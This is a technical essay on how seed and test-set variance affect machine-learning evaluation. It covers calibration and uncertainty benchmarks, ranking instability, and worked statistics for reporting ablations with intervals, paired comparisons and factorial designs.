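New seeds can also change a score without changing how good the network is. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 and found that test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points. When he split the test images in half, the quarter of networks that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. He estimated that accuracy on unlimited new images would have a standard deviation of 0.03 points.

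Calibration explains why the scores still vary. Take a task with two classes, and suppose that a share $q$ of the networks choose class A for certain images, of which a share $q$ really are A. A random network is then wrong on such an image with probability $2q(1-q)$. Across networks, the variance of being right or wrong on it is $q(1-q)$, which is half as much. If mistakes on different images are independent, the variance of accuracy on $n$ images is therefore

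$$\frac{e}{2n}.$$

With a 10% error rate on 10,000 test images, accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.22 points, even if no network is really better than another. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) confirmed with 10,000 runs per setting that most of the variation comes from the finite test set. There, averaging predictions over altered copies of each test image made accuracy more stable but worsened calibration, so a more stable score doesn't always mean a better model.

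A finite test set also biases ECE upward, as *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) shows. If a perfectly calibrated bin holds 100 answers at confidence 0.8, its observed accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.04, so the expected absolute gap between accuracy and confidence is about $0.04\sqrt{2/\pi} = 0.032$ instead of zero. Averaging over more seeds on the same test set doesn't remove this bias, which is largest for well-calibrated models.

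More runs reduce only the variation that researchers let vary. Suppose $k$ runs each have variance $s^2$ and a correlation $\rho$ with one another, perhaps because they share the result of one hyperparameter search. Their average then has variance

$$\frac{s^2}{k}\bigl(1 + (k-1)\rho\bigr).$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, 100 runs are about as precise as five independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found that 100 runs with different starting weights were at best about as precise as two runs in which everything varied, including the hyperparameter search.

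### A score for predicted distributions

Two recent papers on repeated runs in uncertainty estimation mainly use regression, in which a model predicts a number instead of a class. The model gives a probability distribution for that number, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the distribution with the true value $y$:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\bigr)^2\,dz$$

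$F(z)$ is the predicted probability that the number is at most $z$, and $\mathbf{1}[z \ge y]$ is 1 when $z$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. A lower CRPS is better, and it has the same units as $y$. If a model puts all its probability on one number, CRPS is the absolute error.

Suppose one model predicts exactly 10 and another predicts a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. The first model's certainty gives it a better score if the true value is 10 (0 versus 0.23) but a worse score if it is 12 (2 versus 1.45).

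### Rankings that reverse with more training data

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, compared six methods on one synthetic and four real regression datasets. All the methods used small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units:

- **MAP:** a single network that predicts a mean and a variance.
- **MC dropout** and a **deep ensemble**.
- **SWAG:** a method that samples weights from a distribution fitted to the later part of training.
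- **Bayes by Backprop:** a network that learns a distribution for every weight.
- **Conformal prediction:** a method that sets the width of its intervals from errors on held-out examples.

For each training size, they drew 50 random training samples, trained every method on each one and scored it on a fixed test set. The training sample and the seed changed together, so the experiment measures their combined effect. The table gives the probability that MC dropout has a better average CRPS than the ensemble:

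| Dataset | 30 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy (buildings) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Concrete (strength) | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht (hull design) | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

On the synthetic data, the ensemble is better with 30 examples and dropout is better with 50 or more. On Energy, dropout is better with small samples, but the ensemble becomes better at 200. With 50 examples, dropout is almost certainly better on three datasets and almost certainly worse on Yacht, so a single dataset is a poor basis for a general recommendation.

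On the synthetic data, mean CRPS over 50 runs was better for the ensemble with 30 examples (0.223 against 0.240 for dropout) but better for dropout with 50 (0.192 against 0.206). The means therefore show the reversal, although Zhan and colleagues write that mean CRPS alone would not reveal it. A single run of each method could easily miss it. Each method also kept the same training settings at every training-set size, so tuning might change the size at which the ranking reverses.

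The probabilities come from a hierarchical model, which describes the score of method $m$ on training sample $i$ as

$$y_{m,i} = \mu_m + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{m,i}, \qquad \varepsilon_{m,i} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_m^2).$$

Here $\mu_m$ is the method's average score and $\gamma_i$ is the effect of the training sample, which all methods share. An unrepresentative sample can make every method score badly, and $\gamma_i$ separates this shared effect from the differences between methods. The remaining noise, $\sigma_m$, can differ between methods. The model also assumes that the averages $\mu_m$ come from a common distribution, which pulls the noisiest estimates towards the overall mean. Fitting the model gives a range of plausible values for each $\mu_m$, and the table shows how often dropout's value is the lower one.

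### Better on average, worse in many single runs

A probability near 1 means that dropout is almost certainly better on average. It doesn't mean that dropout will win the next run. For that question, Zhan and colleagues define a minimum detectable difference (MDD), the gap at which the better method has an 80% chance of scoring better in a new run:

$$\text{MDD} = 0.84\sqrt{\text{Var}(\mu_A - \mu_B \mid \text{data}) + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

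The factor 0.84 is the 80% point of the standard normal distribution. (The paper's appendix gives 1.28, the 90% point, but its published results fit 0.84.)

With 50 examples on the synthetic data, dropout leads by 0.014, and the standard deviations are 0.015 for dropout and 0.017 for the ensemble. Ignoring the uncertainty in the means,

$$\text{MDD} = 0.84\sqrt{0.015^2 + 0.017^2} = 0.84 \times 0.0227 = 0.019.$$

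The gap of 0.014 is smaller than the MDD. Dropout's chance of winning a single rerun is $\Phi(0.014/0.0227) = 0.73$, so it loses more than a quarter of the time. But averaging over 50 runs reduces the noise in the difference from 0.0227 to 0.0032. The gap is more than four times that, so dropout is almost certainly better on average.

The published values are close to these, with an MDD of 0.021 and a 72% chance. The same simplified calculation for the other training sizes gives:

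| Training examples | Better on average | Gap | MDD | Chance of winning one rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Ensemble | 0.017 | 0.043 | 63% |
| 50 | Dropout | 0.014 | 0.019 | 73% |
| 100 | Dropout | 0.016 | 0.015 | 82% |
| 200 | Dropout | 0.025 | 0.009 | 99% |
| 500 | Dropout | 0.021 | 0.005 | over 99% |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that 80% requires at least 200 examples. The simplified calculation gives 80% at 100, so the threshold is approximate. The noise at 500 is probably too low because all the training samples came from the same pool of 840 examples. Two samples of 500 share about 300 examples on average, so they differ less than two fresh samples would.

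"Detectable" is also a weak standard here, since any lead by the better method counts. Bouthillier and colleagues had proposed a similar measure, the probability that one method beats another in a single run, and suggested 75% as the threshold for a meaningful improvement. They also required the result to be statistically significant, which takes more than one run.

### Variance that peaks at intermediate training sizes

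On the synthetic data, scores became more stable as the training set grew. In a companion paper, *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained four of the methods on six regression datasets, using training sets of 10 to 2,000 examples and again 50 runs per size. On several real datasets, however, the variance of CRPS for MAP and the ensemble rose to a peak at an intermediate size and then fell.

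These are the worst results for MAP on three datasets. The error is the root-mean-square difference between one run and the mean of all 50, as a percentage of that mean:

| Dataset | Training examples | Error of a single run | Runs within 10% of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin8nm | 500 | 40.4% | 14.0% |
| Seoul Bike (bicycle hire) | 100 | 93.6% | 5.9% |
| Tetouan (city power use) | 20 | 77.3% | 0.0% |

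The headline result, 93.6% for Seoul Bike, conflicts with the paper's own table of scores. The error is defined as the standard deviation divided by the mean, and the table gives a standard deviation of 0.48 and a mean of 0.95, which makes the error about 51%. The same calculation gives about 41% for Kin8nm and 79% for Tetouan, in line with the published values. Even at 51%, a single run would be a poor estimate. By comparison, MC dropout's error never exceeded 19% on these three datasets.

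More data can also make the average score worse. On Kin8nm, MAP's mean CRPS rose from 0.62 with 100 examples to 0.83 with 500, then dropped to 0.27 with 1,000. Dropout scored 0.24 with 500 examples and 0.21 with 1,000, so its advantage over MAP shrank from 0.59 to 0.06.

Sometimes one failed run causes the whole peak. On a protein dataset with 200 examples, Bayes by Backprop had an error of 560.5%, with a mean CRPS of 2.50 and a standard deviation of 14.09. One run with a score of about 100 and 49 with scores of about 0.5 would produce these figures. In that case, a typical single run would represent the method better than the mean, and the median would be better than either.

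Zhan and colleagues recommend using the variance to find the training sizes at which single runs are unreliable, citing rank correlations of at least 0.966 between the variance and the single-run error. But both quantities come from the same 50 runs, and the error is the square root of the variance, divided by the mean, so a high correlation is nearly guaranteed. Researchers also need repeated runs to measure the variance.

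### Changing the training loss

The peaks may come from the way MAP and the ensemble learn their variances. For a predicted mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the usual loss and its gradient are

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12 \ln \sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mu} = -\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

When the network predicts a large variance, the gradient that would correct its mean becomes small. At $\sigma = 10$, it is a hundredth of its size at $\sigma = 1$. In an unlucky run, the network may therefore keep predicting inaccurate means with large variances. A modified loss, β-NLL, weakens this effect. In the version tested here, the gradient scales with $1/\sigma$ instead of $1/\sigma^2$, so it falls only to a tenth.

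Zhan and colleagues changed only the loss and reran MAP on Kin8nm, Seoul Bike and Tetouan. The peaks disappeared on all three datasets. On Kin8nm, a smooth power-law curve explained 95% of the change in log variance across training sizes, up from 16%. Training for four times as long, or keeping the best of ten runs, did not remove the peak on Kin8nm. This is good evidence that the loss contributes to the peaks.

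The reason for this is less certain. Zhan and colleagues say that dropout and Bayes by Backprop have no learned variance output, but their appendix lists mean and variance outputs for every method. If the appendix is right, the variance output alone can't explain the peaks, because these two methods have it too and mostly avoid them. In the *Unstable Rankings* experiments, MAP's 90% intervals on Kin8nm contained only 20% of the test values with 500 examples, so its final variances were usually too small rather than too large. Very small variances make the gradient very large, which could also destabilise training. β-NLL would reduce that problem too.

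The two papers also report different results for MAP itself. With 500 examples from Kin8nm, its mean CRPS is 0.56 in one and 0.83 in the other, a difference of almost five standard errors. Both list the same architecture and optimiser settings, so something besides the seed and training sample must differ, perhaps the test split.

### Large image classifiers

The variance peaks are unlikely to carry over directly to classifiers. Zhan and colleagues found no such peaks on four two-class datasets using the Brier score. Large classifiers also train on far more data, which should reduce the effect of the training sample. Researchers still need to compare effects with run-to-run variation, but they have to measure that variation on the models in question.

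Results can vary more between runs when the test images are unfamiliar. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet and estimated the standard deviation of their true accuracy, excluding noise from the finite test set. It was 0.034 points for ordinary photographs and 0.257 points for sketches. Seed variation on ordinary images is therefore a poor guide to seed variation under covariate shift, which many uncertainty benchmarks include.

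In recent OOD detection results, variation across seeds differs widely between datasets. *DUO* (2026) reports the AUROC of a detector over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.0004 on CelebA and 0.017 on CIFAR-100. The mean AUROC on CelebA was 0.9996, which leaves almost no room for variation. Rerunning only the detector would have missed most of the variation in *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025). The average AUROC on CIFAR-10 ranged from 94.02% to 94.17% when only the detector's seed changed, while the standard deviation across three separately trained image networks was 0.4 to 0.6 points.

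Rozumnyi and colleagues varied the test sample by repeatedly drawing 655 images from larger out-of-distribution sets. The overall ranking of 21 detectors stayed mostly the same, but the top two differed by at most 2.6 points of FPR95, about as much as the sampling noise, so their order is uncertain.

Calibration can be just as sensitive to the seed. *MVC-Bench* (2026) tests medical models that combine images and text, with three seeds each. On images of diabetic eye disease, the standard deviation of ECE across seeds was 0.25 percentage points for BioMedCLIP and 2.49 for MedCLIP. The paper's new training method lowered ECE by 1.06 points for BioMedCLIP and 1.75 for MedCLIP. The improvement for MedCLIP is larger but less certain, because it is smaller than the standard deviation.

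Three seeds also give a very rough estimate of the standard deviation. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) notes that, with 95% confidence, the true value may be anywhere from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate. For BioMedCLIP, the true standard deviation could be as high as 1.6 points, which is more than the improvement.

### Language models

Larger models can be less stable than smaller ones. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. Fine-tuning on a small dataset resembles the regression experiments more than ImageNet training does, because it fits a flexible model to a few thousand examples.

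How much calibration results vary between seeds also depends on the model. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) repeats its calibration training with three seeds on four language models. The standard deviation of ECE was at most 0.002 for Vicuna-7B and OLMo-2-7B but larger for Llama-3.1 and Mistral-7B. Mistral's average ECE still fell from 0.335 to 0.149.

Many studies keep the language model fixed and retrain only a probe. In *SpanUQ* (2026), AUROC on a fixed test set had standard deviations of 0.005 to 0.017 across five seeds. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) ran every combination of eight data draws and eight probe seeds. The typical standard deviation was 0.007 across data draws and 0.008 across seeds. Treating all 64 runs as independent would have made the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be, because runs on the same data are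 correlated.

Sampling answers adds variation even without training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points in accuracy over 20 evaluation runs, and the variation was especially large on small sets of competition problems. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) samples ten answers to each question about a photograph and tests uncertainty scores that compare those answers. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best score on one type of question led by 0.041 in AUROC, but a different score came first when the answers were sampled again. Changing the sampling software had a larger effect with another model, raising one score's AUROC from 0.54 to 0.70.

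None of these results measures how much calibration or OOD detection would change if researchers pretrained a large language model again from scratch. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls this too expensive at large scale and instead measures how much benchmark scores fluctuate between the last checkpoints of one run. Those checkpoints share the same starting weights and nearly all of their training, so they could all have the same calibration error even if a model trained from another seed would have a different one.

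## How to report an ablation

Readers can compare an ablation's effect with the variation between runs only if the paper reports both. Many papers don't, and some leave out the ablation altogether.

### How often papers report enough

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complained that researchers often introduce several changes at once without testing them separately. Readers then assume that every change mattered, when perhaps only one did. Their main example is a study by Melis and colleagues, who found that better hyperparameter tuning explained a series of gains that earlier papers had attributed to new architectures. The LSTM, a design from 1997, performed best when all the networks were tuned equally.

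Reviewers often ask for ablations. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) collected about 89,100 reviews of 22,800 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR from 2023 to 2025. Nearly half of the submissions had a review that mentioned ablations. A search aided by a language model found concrete requests for new ablations in the reviews of 5,960 submissions, or about 26%. Authors accepted the requested ablations in 41 of 50 submissions sampled from this group. Authors have a motive to please reviewers, so this is only moderate evidence that the missing ablations were important.

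Measures of uncertainty are missing even more often. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, and according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) examined papers from a 2023 medical imaging conference and found that more than half gave no measure of uncertainty. Among the papers that gave one, 12% of the classification papers and 1% of the segmentation papers reported confidence intervals.

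Older audits found problems in the statistics that papers did report. *NIPS* (2018), a review, found that none of the papers with statistical comparisons explained how these were calculated. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (Shepperd, Guo and colleagues, 2019) found demonstrable errors in 22 of 49 papers on predicting software defects. Sixteen had counts of right and wrong predictions that were inconsistent with one another, and seven had statistical errors; one paper had both.

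These audits cover whole papers, not ablation tables, but ablations probably do no better because researchers tend to spend less computation on them than on the main result.

### What conferences and standards ask for

NeurIPS (2026) rejects papers that lack its checklist without reviewing them. Authors may answer "no" to the question about error bars if they give a reason, such as the amount of computation required. In its guidelines for that question, which *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) reproduces, NeurIPS asks authors to state what varied between runs, how they calculated the error bars, and whether the bars show standard deviations or standard errors.

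A paper can answer "yes" without putting the information where readers need it. *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage* (2026) answers "yes" but gives its confidence intervals only in an appendix, to keep the main tables readable. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) gives a more useful answer, explaining that each seed redraws the data, the splits and the training randomness, and that its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 90.0% of the time in simulations with 50 seeds.

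Other standards fill some of the gaps. NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, from a 2021 language-processing conference, asks for the exact number of runs, the range searched for each hyperparameter, and the criterion for choosing among the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for safety evaluations of AI models, requires a measure of uncertainty and gives full credit only if the report also states the number of runs. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks for sensitivity analyses and for any conditions that make two results incomparable.

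### What to state and why

These rules cover experiments in general. An ablation also has to make clear what changed and what didn't:

| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Whether the claim is about level, ranking or reliance | Each kind of claim needs different evidence |
| The factor and all the settings tested | The effect of a change depends on what replaced the original |
| What stayed fixed and what the researchers tuned again | Retuning can make up for a missing component |
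| The rule for selecting hyperparameters and checkpoints | The rule may favour one metric over another |
| The number of repeated runs and what varied between them | Five seeds on one training sample can't show the effect of a new sample |
| The difference, with an interval | Separate error bars don't directly give the uncertainty of the gap |
| Results for each combination of factors likely to interact | An average can hide effects in opposite directions |
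| Accuracy beside calibration and detection | A change in accuracy can move the other two |
| Comparisons with no clear effect | Without them, chance findings look more reliable |

Stating all the settings matters because "ablation" often doesn't mean removal. Of the 230 ablations that Abramovich and Chechik extracted from published papers, 59% modified a component and 41% removed one. Replacing an energy score with MSP and replacing it with a random number both "ablate" the energy score, but only the comparison with MSP would help someone choose a detector.

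"Five seeds" can also mean different things. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), the seed sets the starting values of the newly added weights and the order of the examples, but every run uses the same generated dataset. In *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation* (2026), the seed also changes the split between training and validation data. Both papers state this, so readers can tell which sources of variation the intervals cover.

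The number of runs is also easy to overstate. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who simulates a million network packets in a single run and treats them as a million independent observations. The equivalent mistake in an ablation is to train one network with a component and one without, test both on 50,000 images, and present the tiny standard error as evidence about the component. Testing on that many images can give a precise estimate of the difference between these two networks, but one training run on each side is not enough to attribute that difference to the component.

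### An interval for the spectral-normalization result

For ERM on ResNet-50 in UIMNET, the AUROC was 0.869 ± 0.003 without spectral normalization and 0.858 ± 0.007 with it. The ± figures are standard deviations over three random splits of the data into training and validation images. If the two sets of runs are independent samples, the difference of −0.011 has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.003^2}{3} + \frac{0.007^2}{3}} = 0.0044.$$

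Three runs give only rough estimates of the standard deviations. Welch's t-test allows for this and for unequal variances. Its multiplier for a 95% interval here is about 3.4, so the interval is −0.011 ± 0.015, or from −0.026 to 0.004. These runs alone don't establish that spectral normalization harms detection. The usual multiplier, 1.96, would give a range from −0.020 to −0.002, which seems to establish harm, but it assumes known standard deviations.

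A reader who mistook the standard deviations for standard errors would get ± 0.026 instead, which is why the NeurIPS guidelines ask authors to state which one they report.

A table row for this result could look like this:

| Change | Runs | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization added | 3 splits per setting | −0.011 (−0.026 to 0.004) | +0.004 (−0.002 to 0.010) | +0.002 (−0.006 to 0.010) |

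The sentence in the text could be:

> For ResNet-50 with ordinary training, adding spectral normalization changed the AUROC for new-class detection by −0.011 across three data splits (95% Welch interval −0.026 to 0.004). The detection score was entropy before temperature scaling, and each setting used the best of its own five hyperparameter trials. The interval includes zero, so these runs do not establish harm or benefit.

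The row also shows that accuracy was almost the same in both settings, so the lower AUROC probably doesn't come from a generally worse classifier.

### Why paired differences would be better

Belghazi and Lopez-Paz used the same three splits for both settings. If one split happens to produce a worse network in either setting, subtracting the two AUROCs for that split removes the shared effect. Across splits, the differences have variance

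$$s_d^2 = s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho s_1 s_2,$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two standard deviations and $\rho$ is the correlation between the paired AUROCs. The higher the correlation, the more precise the estimate. The published averages don't reveal $\rho$, but listing the six individual AUROCs would.

With only three pairs, even the paired interval might include zero. The multiplier for three differences is 4.3, so the correlation would have to exceed 0.91 for the interval to exclude zero. At zero correlation, the paired interval would be ± 0.019, wider than the unpaired one. Pairing is more useful with more runs. With ten splits, the same standard deviations and a correlation of 0.8, the interval would be ± 0.0035, compared with ± 0.0052 without pairing.

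*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends intervals on differences for the same reason, since comparing two methods on the same items cancels the noise they share. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh apply this to individual test cases and point out that the comparison can show which of two models is better without a precise estimate of how good either is.

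Pairing by test case and pairing by split support different conclusions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger population. An interval computed this way predicts how two existing models would compare on new questions, which is enough to choose between two confidence scores for a network already in use. A general claim about spectral normalization also concerns networks that have not been trained yet, so supporting it requires repeated training runs.

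### When an interval is too narrow

The three splits also don't capture one source of variation. ERM and RND are the same classifier when entropy is the score. Without spectral normalization, their AUROCs were 0.869 ± 0.003 and 0.859 ± 0.003. The same calculation gives a difference of 0.010 with an interval from 0.003 to 0.017, which excludes zero even though the methods are identical.

Choosing the largest of several gaps makes such a result more likely, but the hyperparameter search probably contributed too. All three runs behind an AUROC share the hyperparameters the search selected, so the standard deviation doesn't measure how much results would vary if a new search selected others. Repeating the whole search for each split would include this variation in the interval, but would take more compute.

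### The best checkpoint depends on the metric

Researchers usually save a network at several points in training and keep the checkpoint that does best on validation data. In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) trained a segmentation network on driving scenes and found that the best checkpoint came from different epochs under different validation metrics. Their software library can save the best checkpoint for each metric or for a chosen combination of metrics.

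This can distort an ablation. Suppose a network's ECE is 0.03 after 20 epochs and 0.07 after 40, with or without a certain component:

| | Accuracy, epoch 20 | Accuracy, epoch 40 | Checkpoint selected by accuracy | Its ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the component | 90.0% | 92.0% | Epoch 40 | 0.07 |
| With the component | 91.0% | 90.5% | Epoch 20 | 0.03 |

The component makes no difference to ECE at either epoch. It seems to cut ECE by more than half only because it changed the epoch at which accuracy peaked. Plotting each metric over training for both settings would show this.

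Every figure in a table row should come from the same checkpoint. If a paper saves a separate checkpoint for each metric and lists the best accuracy, ECE and FPR95 side by side, there may be no single network that achieves all three.

The benchmark results of Lafage and colleagues also show why a single metric is not enough. These are averages over three runs. Mean IoU, a standard segmentation score, measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions:

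| Method | Mean IoU | ECE | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 71.55% | 0.51% | 57.20% |
| Deep ensemble | 74.93% | 1.58% | 51.40% |
| BatchEnsemble | 64.88% | 2.73% | 48.00% |

The deep ensemble has the best segmentation, but its ECE is three times the single network's, which Lafage and colleagues attribute to data augmentation. Of the seven methods they tested, BatchEnsemble has the best FPR95 and the worst segmentation, so a paper that reported only FPR95 would make it look like the best choice.

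### Reporting a null result

An interval that includes zero isn't evidence that a component has no effect. To support that claim, Krishnamachari recommends choosing the largest difference that would still count as "the same" before the experiment, then checking whether the whole interval lies within that margin of zero.

If the margin for spectral normalization had been 0.01 in AUROC, the single networks wouldn't support a claim of no practical effect, because their interval reaches −0.026. The ensembles of five ERM networks scored 0.874 ± 0.001 without spectral normalization and 0.872 ± 0.002 with it. The difference is −0.002, and its interval, from −0.006 to 0.002, lies inside the margin. The ensembles also use all five hyperparameter trials, so the choice of a winning trial can't affect them. But a margin chosen after the results can be set to give either answer, so testing this one would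 need a new experiment.

Null results can easily go unpublished. NeurIPS (2026) has a category for papers about negative results, but it requires a surprising finding and a deeper analysis of the reasons. An ordinary component that made no clear difference wouldn't qualify, so if researchers leave that result out of their ablation table, it will probably never appear anywhere.

Leaving out null results makes the remaining comparisons misleading. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If a paper reports only the comparison whose interval excludes zero, readers can't tell that the result is probably a coincidence. Naming the main comparison and metric in advance prevents this, and listing the others shows how many comparisons were made.

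### What a claim of reliance needs

Lipton and Steinhardt call ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding a method. To show that a bird classifier relies on the background, researchers need to change the background and keep the bird the same.

An ablation also needs a control change of similar size. Pasting a bird onto a new photograph alters the edges and the lighting as well as the scene, and any of these could lower the network's confidence. A suitable control would paste the same bird onto another background of the same type, such as a different lake for a duck. This produces similar pasting artefacts but keeps a background associated with the correct class.

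Suppose researchers compare two networks this way and measure the average drop in the probability of the correct class:

| Training data | Opposite background | Same type of background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% correlation | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| No correlation | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The last column estimates how much each network responds to the type of background, and the gap of 0.14 estimates how much the correlation in the training data added to that response. The researchers would have to repeat the comparison with new training runs to conclude that such data generally make networks rely on the background.

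The remaining check is ID accuracy. A less accurate network often has more images close to the boundary between two classes, where any disturbance has a larger effect. In Ming and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments, for example, accuracy fell as the correlation rose, so the decline in detection might come partly from a weaker classifier. One remedy is to use an earlier checkpoint of the more accurate network, chosen so that its accuracy matches the other's. If the gap between the networks remains, the difference in final accuracy can't fully explain it. An early checkpoint may also be less confident, so the final checkpoint's results are worth reporting too.

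### How much of the grid to run

With $k$ factors at $L$ levels each, a full grid, or full factorial design, has $L^k$ combinations, and each one needs repeated runs. UIMNET's eight methods required 480 training runs in total, and each run used eight GPUs. *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation* crossed nine datasets, seven methods and ten seeds, which took 630 runs. The subliminal-learning study had about 1,094 runs but needed only 518 GPU-hours, or roughly half a GPU-hour per run. A full grid is therefore feasible only in some fields.

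Changing one factor at a time requires the fewest training runs. For six on-off factors, it needs seven combinations instead of all 64. With five seeds each, that is 35 runs instead of 320. Krishnamachari considers this design a sensible start when there are many factors and little time, but it can't detect interactions between factors.

If researchers can afford only a fixed number of runs, however, the full grid can be more precise. Take three on-off factors, eight trainings and a variance of $\sigma^2$ between runs. Changing one factor at a time gives two runs for each of four combinations, so each estimated effect has variance

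$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} = \sigma^2.$$

The full grid has one run for each of eight combinations. Every main effect compares the four runs that have the component with the four that don't, so its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{4} + \frac{\sigma^2}{4} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The same eight runs serve all three comparisons, but they measure interactions less precisely. In this grid, the difference between a factor's effects at two settings of another factor has variance $2\sigma^2$, four times that of a main effect, so measuring it with the same precision takes four times as many runs.

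Fractional designs run a chosen part of the grid. Half of the eight combinations are enough to estimate three main effects if the factors don't interact. If they do, each estimated main effect includes the interaction between the other two factors. With mixup, ensembling and label smoothing as the factors, the apparent effect of label smoothing would include the interaction between mixup and ensembling. A fractional design would be a poor choice here, because Wen and colleagues found that mixup can greatly worsen an ensemble's calibration.

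A practical compromise is to change one factor at a time, then add the missing combinations for pairs that are likely to interact. Each pair adds one combination. With six factors, even testing all 15 pairs takes only 22 combinations in total, about a third of the full grid. However, this design can't show interactions among three or more factors.

Researchers should fully cross temperature scaling, the choice of confidence score and the set of test images with every other factor. Varying these three doesn't require retraining, and many of the largest interactions in calibration and detection involve them.
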